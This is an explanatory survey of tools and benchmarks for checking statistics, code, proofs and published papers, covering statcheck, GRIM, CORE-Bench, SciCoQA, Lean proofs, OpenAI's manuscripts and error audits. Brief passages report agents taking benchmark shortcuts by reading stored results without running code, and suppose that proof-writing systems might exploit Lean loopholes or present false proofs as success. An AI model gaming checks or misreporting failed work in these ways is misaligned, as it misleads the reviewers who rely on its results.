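Psychologists had programs for checking numbers well before language models could read a paper. One is statcheck, which Sacha Epskamp and Michèle Nuijten developed in the mid-2010s. Psychologists usually report a statistical test in a standard format that gives a test statistic, its degrees of freedom (which depend on the sample size) and a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme if there were no real effect. Statcheck finds these numbers by their format, recomputes the p-value from the other two and compares it with the reported one.

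Suppose a paper reports "*t*(28) = 1.90, *p* = .03". The correct two-sided p-value is about .07, so statcheck would flag the result. It would mark the inconsistency as serious because .03 and .07 fall on opposite sides of .05, the usual threshold for statistical significance. But .03 would be correct for a one-sided test, which counts extreme results in only one direction. The program can search the paper for words such as "one-tailed", though authors don't always include them. In 2016, Nuijten and colleagues reported that about half of the psychology papers they could check had at least one inconsistent p-value, and about one in eight had one that might change a conclusion.

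The GRIM test, by Nick Brown and James Heathers, checks an average of whole-number answers using only the average and the number of people who answered. Suppose 28 people answer a question on a scale of whole numbers from 1 to 7, and a paper gives their average as 3.47. The answers must add up to a whole number. A total of 97 gives an average of 3.46, and a total of 98 gives 3.50. No total gives 3.47, so either the average or the number of people is wrong.

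With 28 answers, only 28 of the hundred two-decimal values between 3.00 and 3.99 are possible, so a wrong average chosen at random would fail the test 72% of the time. The test catches fewer errors as the sample grows, and with 100 or more answers it catches none, because every two-decimal average is possible. It can also flag a correct average when people skip questions. If only 19 of the 28 people had answered, a total of 66 would correctly give 3.47, and the paper's only mistake would be not reporting that 19 people answered.

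### Which numbers should agree

Both tests apply to one narrow pattern. They would miss the invented paper's claim of a 2.7-point gain, because a program built for p-values does not compare a sentence in the abstract with the difference between two averages in a table. A language model can read the sentence, work out which rows it describes and decide what calculation should reproduce the figure. Ordinary code can then do the arithmetic, as it does in Skepthical.

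The reviewer of Shi et al.'s preprint checked a rate by hand. A table gave one system's rate of invented references as 2.9%, but listed one failed and one corrupted reference out of 49, which is 4.1%. The division is easy, but the reviewer had to see that both kinds of fault should count towards the rate. Counting only the failed reference gives 2.0%, which doesn't match the published figure either.

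The same skill includes knowing when numbers need not agree. Li and colleagues give CiteTracer's accuracy on the altered references as 97.1% in their abstract and 97.55% later in the paper. The higher figure counts a correct verdict of real, uncertain or fabricated, while the lower one also requires the system to identify the type of fault. A program that compared the two because both are called "accuracy" would wrongly report a contradiction. False alarms about numbers will often come from comparing figures that measure different things, even when every calculation is correct.

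Extraction causes other false alarms. Tables in a PDF have no reliable internal structure, so software has to reconstruct the rows and columns from positions on the page. If it misreads the score of 70.4 in the invented paper as 76.4, the average becomes 80.5 instead of 79.0, and the checker reports an error that the team never made. If software reads each number correctly 99% of the time and makes its mistakes independently, about a third of tables with 40 numbers will contain at least one misreading. Language models reduced extraction errors in Li and colleagues' tests on reference lists. A rule-based parser extracted volume numbers with 93.5% accuracy, and having a language model reread the text raised this to 99.8%. Accuracy on identifiers was lower, at 96.5% even when the model could also see an image of the page.

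Figures pose a different difficulty because a bar chart may contain no digits. A model can estimate from a bar's height that a score is about 73. That would expose a claim of 83 in the text, but not a claim of 73.4 when the true value is 72.8. A checker can catch errors this small only if the authors release the data behind the chart.

Some wrong numbers are consistent with the rest of the text, so arithmetic can't expose them. Retraction Watch's report on the *Lancet* audit gives the number of fabricated references as 4,406, with two digits swapped. Nothing else in the article contradicts that figure, and a quoted remark about "over 4,000" fits both it and the correct one. A reader has to consult another account of the audit to find the mistake. Checking a copied number is therefore the same task as checking whether a source supports a claim.

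### What plain programs had already solved

Programs could look up an identifier, compare two titles, recompute a p-value and rule out an impossible average before language models existed. When an AI system does these things well, its score may reflect the database or code it calls more than any ability the model has gained. Language models mostly help by preparing the input. They repair a garbled reference or find the table that a sentence describes, which lets the older checks run on papers that don't follow a standard format.

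Existence checks come close to a fixed standard of finding 80% of errors with no more than one in ten flags being false. The *Lancet* audit met the limit on false flags, and the audit of physical sciences and computing narrowly missed it, but neither measured how many fabrications it overlooked. Checks of details do not yet meet the standard in ordinary use. On the collected references, even the best system, CiteAudit's own, had a precision of 75%, so about one flag in four was false.

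Citation checking was the last skill to appear in the experiment by Zubeldia and colleagues, which tested only misreports of real sources. If the test had used invented titles instead, citation checking would have been among the first skills for any system that searched a database. Checking whether a source supports a claim still requires access to the source's text, which may be behind a paywall.

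## Tests of checking code and proofs

A machine can check code and proofs more completely than any other part of a paper. It can run a script and check every step of a formal proof. The reviewer still has to decide whether the code or formal proof matches what the paper describes. In the tests below, AI systems ran nearly every working script they were given, but missed more than half of the known discrepancies between a paper's code and its text.

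### Three questions about code

A reviewer can ask whether the code runs, whether it contains a bug, and whether it does what the paper says. Running the code answers the first question, at least for one computer and one set of data. To look for bugs, programmers write tests, which run a piece of code on inputs whose correct outputs they already know. But these tests can miss bugs that appear only on other inputs. A function that takes two 32-bit whole numbers has 2<sup>64</sup> possible inputs, and a computer that tested a billion per second would need almost 600 years to try them all.

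Suppose the code for the invented paper on text classifiers includes a function that scores each training message for suspicion and deletes the most suspicious ones. By mistake, the function sorts the scores without reordering the messages to match. It passed a test on three messages because they happened to be in the right order already, but on the real data it deletes messages more or less at random. Research code is especially hard to test because often nobody knows the right output in advance. Here, the researchers ran the experiment because they didn't know how much the deletion rule would help.

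The third question can have a bad answer even when the code works as intended. If the paper says the team chose the cut-off on validation data, but the programmer meant to choose it on the test data, every test she wrote would still pass.

### Running the code that authors supply

*CORE-Bench* addresses the first question. The original 2024 version has 270 tasks from 90 papers in computer science, social science and medicine. In each task, an AI agent must use a paper's code to reproduce its results and answer questions about them. At the hardest of three levels, it gets only the code, the data and a README file, so it must install the right software and work out which commands to run. In 2024, the best agent solved 60% of the tasks at the easiest level.

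Scores at the hardest level were still low a year later. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports 35.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 26.7% for GPT-5, both running in CORE-Agent, a scaffold supplied by the benchmark's creators. By June 2026, the best agents could solve all or nearly all of the tasks. For *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) read the agents' logs and found 15 tasks with faults such as wrong reference answers, and another 20 that allowed shortcuts. For example, an agent could sometimes read the result from a file already in the package, without running anything. Claude Opus 4.6 solved all 39 tasks in a corrected set, and several agents built on GPT models solved 38. Two agents also solved all 19 tasks in a separate set, mostly from engineering and physics.

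It is hard to say when models acquired this skill, because their scores depend so much on the scaffold. GPT-5 scored 26.7% in CORE-Agent and 84.6% on the corrected tasks in Codex CLI, OpenAI's own coding tool. The corrections explain some of that difference, but GPT-5.4 showed a similar gap on identical tasks at the same reasoning setting, scoring 51.3% in CORE-Agent and 94.9% in Codex CLI. Opus 4.6 earned its perfect score in CORE-Agent, so that scaffold does not hold back every model. A researcher who tested GPT-5 only in CORE-Agent could have concluded that it lacked a skill it mostly had.

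A more serious limitation is that all the code in CORE-Bench works. Its tasks come from Code Ocean, a site that hosts research code with everything needed to run it, and include only packages that the benchmark's creators could reproduce. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) criticises this choice and notes that in some fields more than half of computational results fail to reproduce even with the original data and code. When a reviewer's run gives a different number from the paper, she has to decide whether the paper is wrong or she made a mistake, and CORE-Bench does not test that decision. Another benchmark, REPRO-Bench, includes social-science papers that reproduce badly and asks agents to score each paper's reproducibility from 1 to 4. Agents still perform poorly on it, according to the same 2026 paper.

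The agents' own confidence would not help an editor much in choosing which failed reproductions to repeat either. Nadgir and colleagues asked five agents how confident they were after each run. The agents succeeded in 93% of runs but reported an average confidence of 32%, and their confidence separated successes from failures no better than guessing.

Agents are already useful as assistants, though. In a small randomised experiment on 20 papers, people working with an agent reproduced results about twice as fast as people working alone. The true gain is probably larger, because a fifth of the unaided attempts reached the three-hour limit unfinished.

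### Comparing the code with the paper

Baumgärtner and Gurevych (2026) tested the third question in *SciCoQA*. They collected 92 real mismatches between papers and code from complaints users posted on the code-hosting site GitHub and from reports by researchers who tried to reproduce published work. They also had GPT-5 plant 543 mismatches by altering the code of other papers. In one real case, the paper lets two learned parameters take any value, but the code first maps both into the range between 0 and 1.

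Baumgärtner and Gurevych counted only mismatches that meaningfully changed the method, leaving out ordinary bugs and settings that a user could correct from the command line. They gave each of 22 models the paper and the code in a single prompt and had it list the mismatches. A smaller model then compared each list with the answer key. On a sample, its decisions agreed with the researchers' at an F1 score of 87.5 out of 100.

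The best models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, found 46.7% of the real mismatches. GPT-5 found 70% of the planted ones, but GPT-5 had also written those, so the real set is the better measure of how many mismatches a model finds.

The models were best at noticing when the code lacked a step the paper described, and worst at noticing when the code did something important that the paper left out. Baumgärtner and Gurevych explain that everything in a paper's method should appear in the code, so a model can go through the paper and look for each item in the code. Code, however, contains many details that no paper needs to mention, and the model has to decide which ones matter. The seven planted errors that every system missed in Litvak's psychology papers were also omissions from the text.

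Longer inputs lowered the detection rate, as expected from the locality argument. The median paper and its code totalled about 57,000 tokens, and more than a quarter of the pairs exceeded 100,000. When the models received only the code, they still found about half as many real mismatches as they did with both paper and code, partly because READMEs often summarise the paper and partly because the models may have read it in training. Most of the leading models did worst on the newest papers. Reviewers mainly handle new papers, so the 46.7% may overstate how well the models would do in review. But the models worked in one pass and could not run anything, and the results from CORE-Bench suggest that a good scaffold might raise the score considerably.

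To measure precision, Baumgärtner and Gurevych checked by hand what three models reported about 20 papers. They added the valid new mismatches to the known ones, for a total of 129.

| Model | Precision (%) | Detection rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.6 | 41.1 |
| GPT-5 | 88.0 | 51.2 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 69.9 | 55.8 |

These papers averaged more than six mismatches each, and precision would be lower for papers that matched their code better. But Gemini made only three false reports in 20 papers, so an editor would see about one for every seven papers even if there were nothing to find. That is a small burden compared with the false flags that leading systems raised about mathematics. The main weakness is the detection rates, which are probably too high because the 129 mismatches exclude any that neither the models nor earlier readers noticed. Baumgärtner and Gurevych consider missed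 mismatches more dangerous than false reports, which a person can discard.

### Grading code against a list of requirements

Neither CORE-Bench nor SciCoQA tests whether code is correct, because CORE-Bench starts from code that works and SciCoQA excludes bugs by definition. *PaperBench* (2025) comes closest. In it, AI agents try to replicate machine-learning papers by writing the code themselves. A rubric for each paper divides the replication into small requirements, and a grader decides whether the agent's code meets each one.

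The researchers wanted a model to do this grading, so they first tested several. They graded partial replications of five papers by hand and compared the models' decisions with their own. They chose o3-mini, an OpenAI model from early 2025, which had an F1 score of 0.83 and cost $66 per paper. Current models would very likely agree with people more often.

However, someone who understood the paper had to write the rubric, deciding which parts of the code mattered and what would count as getting each one right. These decisions are a large part of a reviewer's work, and a reviewer of a new submission has to make them without a rubric.

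### One short proof, graded three ways

Researchers grade mathematical work by its final answer, step by step, or as a whole. The differences are easiest to see in an example. The question is which is the largest whole number that divides *n*³ − *n* for every odd number *n*, and a model gives this solution:

1. *n*³ − *n* = (*n* − 1) × *n* × (*n* + 1), which is a product of three consecutive numbers.
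2. Since *n* is odd, *n* − 1 and *n* + 1 are both even, so the product is divisible by 4.
3. One of any three consecutive numbers is divisible by 3, and the product is even, so it is divisible by 6.
4. A number divisible by both 4 and 6 is divisible by 4 × 6 = 24.
5. When *n* = 3, the product is 24, so no larger number can always divide it.
6. The answer is therefore 24.

Step 4 is false, because 12 is divisible by both 4 and 6 but not by 24. The answer is still right. One of any two consecutive even numbers is divisible by 4, so the product is divisible by 8. It is also divisible by 3, and therefore by 24.

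A program that compares final answers gives full marks when an answer, such as 24, matches the answer key. Many theorems have no final answer for it to compare.

A grader who looks for the first wrong step stops at step 4. This result is the most useful to the author because it shows what to repair. A stricter rule would also count step 6 as wrong because it relies on step 4, but not step 5, which is independent of step 4.

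A grader of the **whole proof** has to decide how much the gap matters. A lenient grader might take off a mark or two, since the repair takes one line, and a strict one might reject the proof. Whole-proof grading can also catch a fault that belongs to no single step. Suppose the model had repaired step 4 and ended the proof by stating that 24 always divides the product. Every line would be true, but the proof would not answer the question because it would not rule out a larger divisor.

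### Tests of finding wrong steps

ProcessBench (2024), an early benchmark, tests whether models can find the first wrong step in a step-by-step solution to a mathematics problem, or recognise that every step is correct. Models soon wrote better solutions, with mistakes that were harder to see. Hard2Verify (2025) therefore uses leading models' solutions to problems from very recent mathematical Olympiads, and favours open-ended problems, which a program cannot grade by comparing answers. Under its stricter rule, a step is wrong if it contains a mistake or follows from an earlier mistake. The researchers took this rule from competitions, where a solution must be entirely correct to earn full points.

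The rule that steps depending on a mistake also count as wrong affects what a score means. Suppose a 20-step solution goes wrong at step 5 and every later step depends on that one. Under the rule, 16 steps are wrong, and a checker that points out only the original mistake finds one of the 16, even though that is all the author needed to know. Without the rule, only step 5 is wrong, and a checker that approves everything judges 95% of the steps correctly but accepts the false proof. For a reviewer, the share of false proofs that a checker accepts is more informative than its accuracy on steps.

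Measuring that share on research mathematics requires experts who can tell which proofs are false, so the answer keys are expensive and usually small. In February 2026, OpenAI tried an unreleased model on the ten problems of First Proof, a challenge written by specialists in several fields. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) notes that such proofs are hard to check without expert review.

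Experts are not always sure that a proof is correct either. In 1998, Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the way grocers stack oranges. A leading journal appointed twelve referees, who said after four years that they were 99% certain the proof was correct, according to the Spanish Xataka article *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es*. Hales decided that only a computer could settle whether it was correct. In 2003 he announced a project to formalise the proof, which he finished in 2014.

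### What a formal proof settles

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In Lean, a large program first translates what the author wrote into a minimal language. A much smaller program, the kernel, then checks the translation step by step. Programmers have written several versions of the kernel in different languages. *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* (Hindustan Times) explains that a bug in one version is unlikely to be present in another, so people can run the same proof through all of them.

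Lean would reject the faulty solution above. At step 4, the author would have to supply a proof that every number divisible by 4 and 6 is divisible by 24, and no such proof exists. Lean's kernel doesn't assess how serious the gap is or how easily the author could repair it. Confident prose also has no effect on its result, though it can affect the grade a language model gives a proof.

But the kernel only checks that the proof establishes the formal statement. For the example, an author might write this:

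`theorem odd_cube (n : ℤ) (h : Odd n) : 24 ∣ n ^ 3 - n`

In words, 24 divides *n*³ − *n* for every odd whole number *n*. Lean would accept a correct proof of this theorem, although the theorem omits half of the answer, that no larger number works. Lean would also accept a correct proof with 12 in place of 24. A reader therefore has to compare the formal statement with the paper's claim and check the definitions of any specialised terms in the statement. A subtly wrong definition is much harder to notice than a wrong number.

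Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, discusses how to check Lean proofs in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his Xena blog. Xataka summarises the checks as four questions: whether the statement is the right one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves exactly that statement, and whether it exploits a flaw in Lean. The last question matters more for proofs written by AI, because a system trained to get proofs accepted might find a loophole instead of a proof, and Lean has had at least one such flaw. Software can largely answer the last three questions, but deciding whether the statement is the right one still requires someone who understands the mathematics.

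The work needed to answer the first question depends on the statement, not the length of the proof. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers, with the help of Claude. He published about 17 million lines of Lean and no conventional proof. Nobody can read that much code, but the statement relied on a one-line definition that was already in Lean's shared library. Dozens of people compiled the code, and every version of the kernel accepted it. Andrew Sutherland of MIT, who ran some of the checks, put the chance of something being amiss at "approximately zero", Xataka reports. The Kepler referees were far less certain of the proof they reviewed.

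### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written largely by an unreleased model. The manuscripts are grouped into 372 families, each containing a main result and sometimes its consequences or alternative proofs. The model had attempted roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. OpenAI warned that results without a formal proof might contain errors. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42% of the main results had a formalisation in Lean.

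OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after releasing them because a wrong sign invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). None of the three had a Lean proof. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. Some changes repaired proofs or corrected claims, but one only updated a citation, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

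Some manuscripts did come with Lean code, but an editor who checked only that the code compiled would not always have verified the paper's main theorem. theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the social network Mastodon, quotes a passage in which Buzzard counts 290 theorems with Lean code. In around 38 of them, or about one in eight, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One manuscript's claimed result is a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. Buzzard considers the corollary impressive in itself and points out that OpenAI never claimed the code proved more.

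A formal proof can also establish the right theorem by a different argument from the paper's. In September, OpenAI announced that the same model had solved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and published Lean code with the paper. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the code does not correspond to the written proof, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two separate proofs. If so, the theorem is proved, but the written proof that mathematicians would read and build on remains unchecked.

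More than half of the main results had no formal proof. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), Sutherland expects most of these to be correct or repairable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. The blogger thezvi is more optimistic in *New Math from OpenAI*, arguing that the model must be good at checking its own work because many mathematicians would love to find a mistake and had found few.

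A rough calculation gives his argument some support. The model failed to solve about 3,600 of the problems. If it had written a plausible false proof for each and its checks had accepted 5% of them, about 180 of the 372 published results would be false. At 1%, about 36 would be. But the calculation depends on how often the model wrote a false proof instead of admitting that it had failed, and outsiders don't know that. Sutherland wants OpenAI to also publish the problems that the model couldn't solve. If OpenAI included the model's attempts, mathematicians could measure how many false proofs the checks had caught.

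The small number of known errors is also weak evidence because few people have read the manuscripts closely so far. Buzzard looked at 30 in number theory, his own area, and told *New Scientist* that seven seemed relevant to him and that one of those had a formal proof. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts "AI slop". Melissa Lee of Monash University said a colleague couldn't follow the paper on one of his favourite problems. Infobae reports that by late November OpenAI had corrected further manuscripts for faults that invalidated their conclusions.

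Lee also asked another AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to check one of the best-known results. It called the result a serious hallucination that nobody should cite without a full expert audit, according to 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки*. Nobody has shown that the result is wrong. The model may have found a real gap, or it may have rejected the claim because it seemed too good to be true. Until recently, a checker could have rejected every claimed solution to a famous problem without reading the proof and almost always been right. Such a checker would pass a test made only of false proofs, so a proof-grading benchmark also needs correct proofs of surprising results.

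### Whether code or proofs came first

Getting supplied code to run was the first of the tasks AI systems do themselves to meet a fixed standard. By June 2026, systems with a good scaffold almost always succeeded if the code worked. However, this part of code review requires the least judgment. AI systems have not met the standard for finding mismatches between code and paper, which is that they catch 80% of errors and no more than one in ten of their flags is false. The best models in SciCoQA met or nearly met the limit on false flags, but they missed about half of the mismatches.

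AI systems don't yet meet that standard when checking proofs in ordinary prose either. The systems that found most of the mathematical errors Zubeldia and colleagues planted also raised too many false flags. Those errors were altered equations, which are probably easier to find than a missing assumption, so the high detection rates don't show that models learned to check proofs before code.

Lean checks formal proofs to the strictest standard, but it is older than the AI models that now use it. AI systems have added the ability to write formal proofs in large numbers. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026), by Avigad, Buzzard and other experts in formalisation, describes AI as remarkably good at proving theorems "both formally and informally". It also warns that a rush to formalise everything could do lasting damage. Once an AI system has written the formal proof, the reviewer has to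 check only the statement and its definitions. Most research code can't be checked in a comparable way, because researchers describe their method only in prose.

Comparing AI systems with people does not clearly show which of these skills comes first. Reviewers rarely have time to examine code closely, and Baumgärtner and Gurevych note that mismatches between paper and code usually surface only after publication, when someone tries to reproduce the work. A model that finds 46.7% of them probably does better than a reviewer who never opens the code. It does worse than the people who supplied the answer key, who found every mismatch in it but may have spent weeks on a single paper. An AI system may also outperform a hurried referee on proofs.

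## Audits of real errors in published papers

Most of the scores so far come from errors that experimenters planted. Natural errors are usually a harder test because authors, and often reviewers, have already removed many of the obvious ones. In SciCoQA, for example, GPT-5 found a larger share of the planted mismatches between papers and code than any model found of the real ones.

### What an answer key leaves out

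An answer key for real errors in published papers lists only the errors that someone noticed and reported, so an AI system may be right when it flags an error that isn't in the key.

Sebastian Pios, a theoretical chemist at Zhejiang Lab in Hangzhou, used an AI model to predict the boiling points of molecules, and the predictions kept disagreeing with a reference database that dates back more than 75 years. He assumed the model was wrong until he read the original literature and found that the errors were in the database, according to Qazinform's *AI uncovers decades-old mistakes in scientific papers*. If he had used the database as an answer key, he would have marked those correct predictions as mistakes.

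An incomplete answer key makes a checker's precision look too low. Suppose a paper contains five real errors and the key lists one of them. A checker raises four flags, and three are correct, including the listed one. Its true precision is 75%, but its precision scored against the key is 25%. The measured detection rate is uncertain too, because the errors nobody has caught may be even harder to find than the listed ones.

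### Ninety-one errors that authors admitted

*When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, by Son, Hong and colleagues, introduced the SPOT test in May 2025 with the aim of having an answer key that nobody could dispute. The researchers collected papers that authors had withdrawn from arXiv and comments from PubPeer, a website where anyone can criticise a published paper. GPT-4o discarded complaints that did not point to a specific place in the paper or that a reader could confirm only with other papers, data or code. The researchers then kept papers from 2024 onwards whose authors had acknowledged the error, and annotators confirmed that each error was visible. This left 83 papers with 91 errors, of which 59 led to a published correction and 32 to a retraction.

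Ten models received the text and images of each paper and had to list every error with its location. A flag counted as correct only if its location matched the answer key and GPT-4.1 classified it as describing the same error. OpenAI's o3 did best. It detected 21.1% of the errors, and 6.1% of its flags were correct. Gemini 2.5 Pro came second on detection, with 10.1%.

o3's two scores imply that it raised about 315 flags in a run, or nearly four per paper, and that about 19 of them matched the key. Son and colleagues count all the others as false. They say their case studies with experts suggest that real errors outside the key are highly unlikely, but that is a strong assumption. In one example on the project page for *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, Gemini objects that a materials-science paper gives a surface area in square centimetres per gram instead of square metres, a ten-thousandfold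 error. If the paper does print the wrong unit, Gemini was right, but its flag would still count as false unless the key listed that error.

The models differed sharply in what they found. The table gives the percentage of errors found in at least one of four runs, for the two largest categories.

| Type of error | Errors in key | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning |
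|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equations and proofs | 37 | 62.6 | 36.4 | under 5 | under 5 |
| Duplicated or manipulated figures | 27 | 0 | 0 | 44.4 | 33.3 |

Of the remaining 27 errors, 18 are mismatches between values in the text, tables and figures, four are misused statistics, three are wrongly identified materials and two are faults in the experimental setup. Across all categories, o3 found 37.8% of the errors in at least one of four runs, which implies that it found roughly 40% of these 27.

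GPT-4.1 beat o3 on figures but did much worse on equations, which is evidence against a single underlying ability. But comparing images for signs of reuse is a fairly separate skill that doesn't fit well under any of the seven a reviewer of the invented paper would need. The reversal is therefore weaker evidence about whether those seven skills develop together.

Only two of the 91 errors in SPOT concern the setup of an experiment. Design flaws may be more common in published papers than this count suggests, because authors can defend a missing control as a reasonable choice but can hardly deny a wrong sign once someone points it out. The filters also removed errors that require code, data or another paper to confirm. SPOT therefore provides almost no evidence about how well AI systems check methods, citations or code.

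### Papers withdrawn from arXiv

For *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs*, Zhang and Abernethy built a larger set from withdrawn arXiv papers alone. They selected 1,225 papers whose authors had said clearly what was wrong, and left out errors that a reader could not detect from the manuscript. The papers' authors initially missed these errors, but reviewers may never have checked for them, because arXiv does not require peer review.

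The researchers tested five models from spring 2025 on 245 of the papers, about half of them in mathematics and more than a quarter in physics. Each model listed up to five critical problems, and it got credit only if two AI judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, agreed that one of these was exactly the error the paper's authors had described. The best model was again o3, which found the error in 48.2% of papers when it read the PDF and 50.6% when it read the LaTeX source, the file from which authors produce the PDF. Claude 3.7 Sonnet found it in 11.0% of papers with the PDF and 24.1% with the source. It reported no problems in 64.9% of the papers when it read PDFs, so its lower score may partly reflect trouble reading that format.

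The choice of judge mattered even more than the format. With Gemini as the only judge, o3 would have been credited with finding 80.4% of the errors, compared with 50.2% when o3 judged its own reports. In one case, a withdrawal notice mentioned equation 13 and a model flagged an unnumbered equation, and Gemini rated it "extremely likely" that they were the same. Requiring both judges to agree removes much of this leniency, but no expert checked the final verdicts.

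Zhang and Abernethy also asked the judges whether each reported problem was real, even if it didn't match the authors' description. On average, both judges accepted 29.5% of the problems that o3 listed for a paper. Counted separately, the o3 judge accepted 36.9% and the Gemini judge 55.0%. These figures don't rely on the incomplete answer key, but the judges are models that may share the checker's misunderstandings.

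o3 thus found 21% of the natural errors in one test and 48% in the other. Much of the gap probably comes from the mix of errors, since o3 found none of SPOT's duplicated figures and the withdrawn papers are mostly mathematical. SPOT also counted an error as found only if the model located it correctly. The three-pass reviewer that Teo and colleagues tested on withdrawn papers did worse than o3 did in either test, but it was writing ordinary reviews and had not been told to list critical problems. Detection rates for natural errors therefore vary, even among systems of about the same age.

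Those systems are also old. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and models have since become much better at finding planted errors. They have very likely improved at finding natural errors too, so the scores of 21% and 48% are baselines that probably understate what a reviewer could expect from a model in late 2026.

### People who check every flag

In *To Err Is Human* (2025), Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues avoided relying on an incomplete answer key by having people examine everything their checker flagged in a sample of papers.

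The checker uses two copies of GPT-5. The first reads a paper and lists objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas, miscalculated table entries and statements that contradict each other. The second rechecks the list and deletes items it considers false alarms. It marks a mistake as potentially substantive if the mistake could change a result or mislead a typical reader. Both have instructions to ignore experimental design, novelty and writing quality. A smaller model then sorts the mistakes into four types.

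Bianchi and colleagues ran the checker on 2,500 papers from ICLR, NeurIPS and the journal TMLR. It flagged at least one mistake in 99.2% of the papers, and an average of 4.7 per paper. To measure precision, the researchers randomly picked 60 papers with at least one potentially substantive mistake and divided them among themselves to check. They confirmed 263 of the 316 flags, a precision of 83.2%.

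A 2018 paper gave the size of a dataset as 30 million pairs when the true figure was about 0.3 million. The checker caught this without a search tool, so it must have known the right size from training. In another paper, a theorem about neural networks on graphs states that the network never gives two different graphs the same output. The proof assumes that if two graphs produce the same combined output, the outputs came from the same set of points in each graph. The checker objected that equal outputs show only that the collections of values match, and the values could belong to different points.

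Precision was 83% here, compared with 6% in SPOT. GPT-5 is a stronger model than o3, and the second copy removes some false alarms, but the scoring also differs. Bianchi and colleagues checked whether each flag was a real mistake, while the SPOT researchers checked whether it was the mistake the authors had admitted. Few conference papers receive a published correction, so if Bianchi and colleagues had scored their 316 flags against corrections, nearly all would probably have counted as false. Their 60 papers averaged more than four confirmed mistakes each. If the papers in SPOT are at all similar, many of o3's roughly 296 "false" flags could have been right.

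However, the 83% figure may somewhat overstate the checker's precision. The people who judged the flags had also built the checker, and they sampled only papers in which it had flagged something potentially substantive. Such papers may contain more real mistakes than most, which would raise precision. Even if the figure is accurate, about one flag in six was wrong, and the fixed standard used so far allows only one in ten.

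The checker was fairly good at telling serious mistakes from trivial ones. The researchers considered 86 of the 263 confirmed mistakes substantive. The checker had marked 62 of these as substantive, along with 14 that the researchers considered minor. Judging how much a mistake matters to a paper is a much narrower task than judging how much the paper matters to its field, but it requires some understanding of what the paper's argument depends on.

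People can confirm the mistakes the checker flagged, but this doesn't give a detection rate, because nobody knows how many it missed. To measure one, Bianchi and colleagues planted 90 errors in copies of five of their own papers, and the checker found 60% of them. The table shows the types of mistake it flagged in published papers and how often it found each type when planted.

| Type of mistake | Share of flags in published papers (%) | Planted mistakes found (%) |
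|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and formulas | 54.0 | 66.7 |
| Text | 31.4 | 55.9 |
| Tables and figures | 9.3 | 61.9 |
| Cross-references | 5.3 | 53.8 |

About half of the objective mistakes in these papers seem to be mathematical. Mathematics has a 54% share in the first column, but the checker is best at finding mathematical mistakes. Dividing each type's share by its detection rate corrects for this and lowers mathematics to about 50% of the total, assuming that precision is the same for every type. If the checker finds natural mistakes as often as planted ones, the average paper contains about 6.5 mistakes (4.7 × 0.83 ÷ 0.60), and more if natural mistakes are harder to find.

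The average number of flags per NeurIPS paper rose 55%, from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. Part of this increase could come from a rule change, because NeurIPS didn't require authors to put appendices in the main file until 2024–2025. But Bianchi and colleagues still found an increase when they analyzed only the first ten pages. False alarms are also unlikely to explain the whole increase. If 83% of the flags were correct in 2021, that share would have to have fallen to about 54% by 2025 for the number of real mistakes per paper to have stayed the same. The rise doesn't show that authors became more careless, though, because papers may have come to contain more formulas per page.

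### Rerunning the best papers at ICML

A checker that only reads a paper cannot tell whether the experiments produce the reported numbers. In July 2026, SAI Labs, which Chenhao Tan of the University of Chicago co-founded, published an audit in which AI agents tried to check this. It covered all 168 papers that ICML chose for oral presentation that year, about 0.7% of the 23,918 submissions. The agents extracted each paper's claims, downloaded its code, models and data, ran the experiments and compared the results with the text.

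The fullest press account, 虎嗅网's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), reports that 104 of the papers had public code and that the agents completed 105 full reruns. (These counts are inconsistent unless the agents reran one paper without public code.) The agents reproduced more than 40% of the claims in 34 papers and more than 80% in eight. In the median paper, they reproduced 28% to 30% of the claims, depending on how many testable claims a paper needed in order to be included.

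Press accounts disagree about how many claims agents had to reproduce for a paper to be counted. Qazinform reports that agents reproduced "more than two" claims in 34 of the 92 papers with at least five testable claims. By that rule, a paper with 20 claims would qualify with three, or 15%. The business magazine Inc. Russia uses the same 92 papers but gives the threshold as more than two in five claims, which matches the 40% that 虎嗅网 reports. The 40% threshold is therefore probably right. Whether the total is 105 or 92 papers matters less, since 34 is 32% of 105 and 37% of 92.

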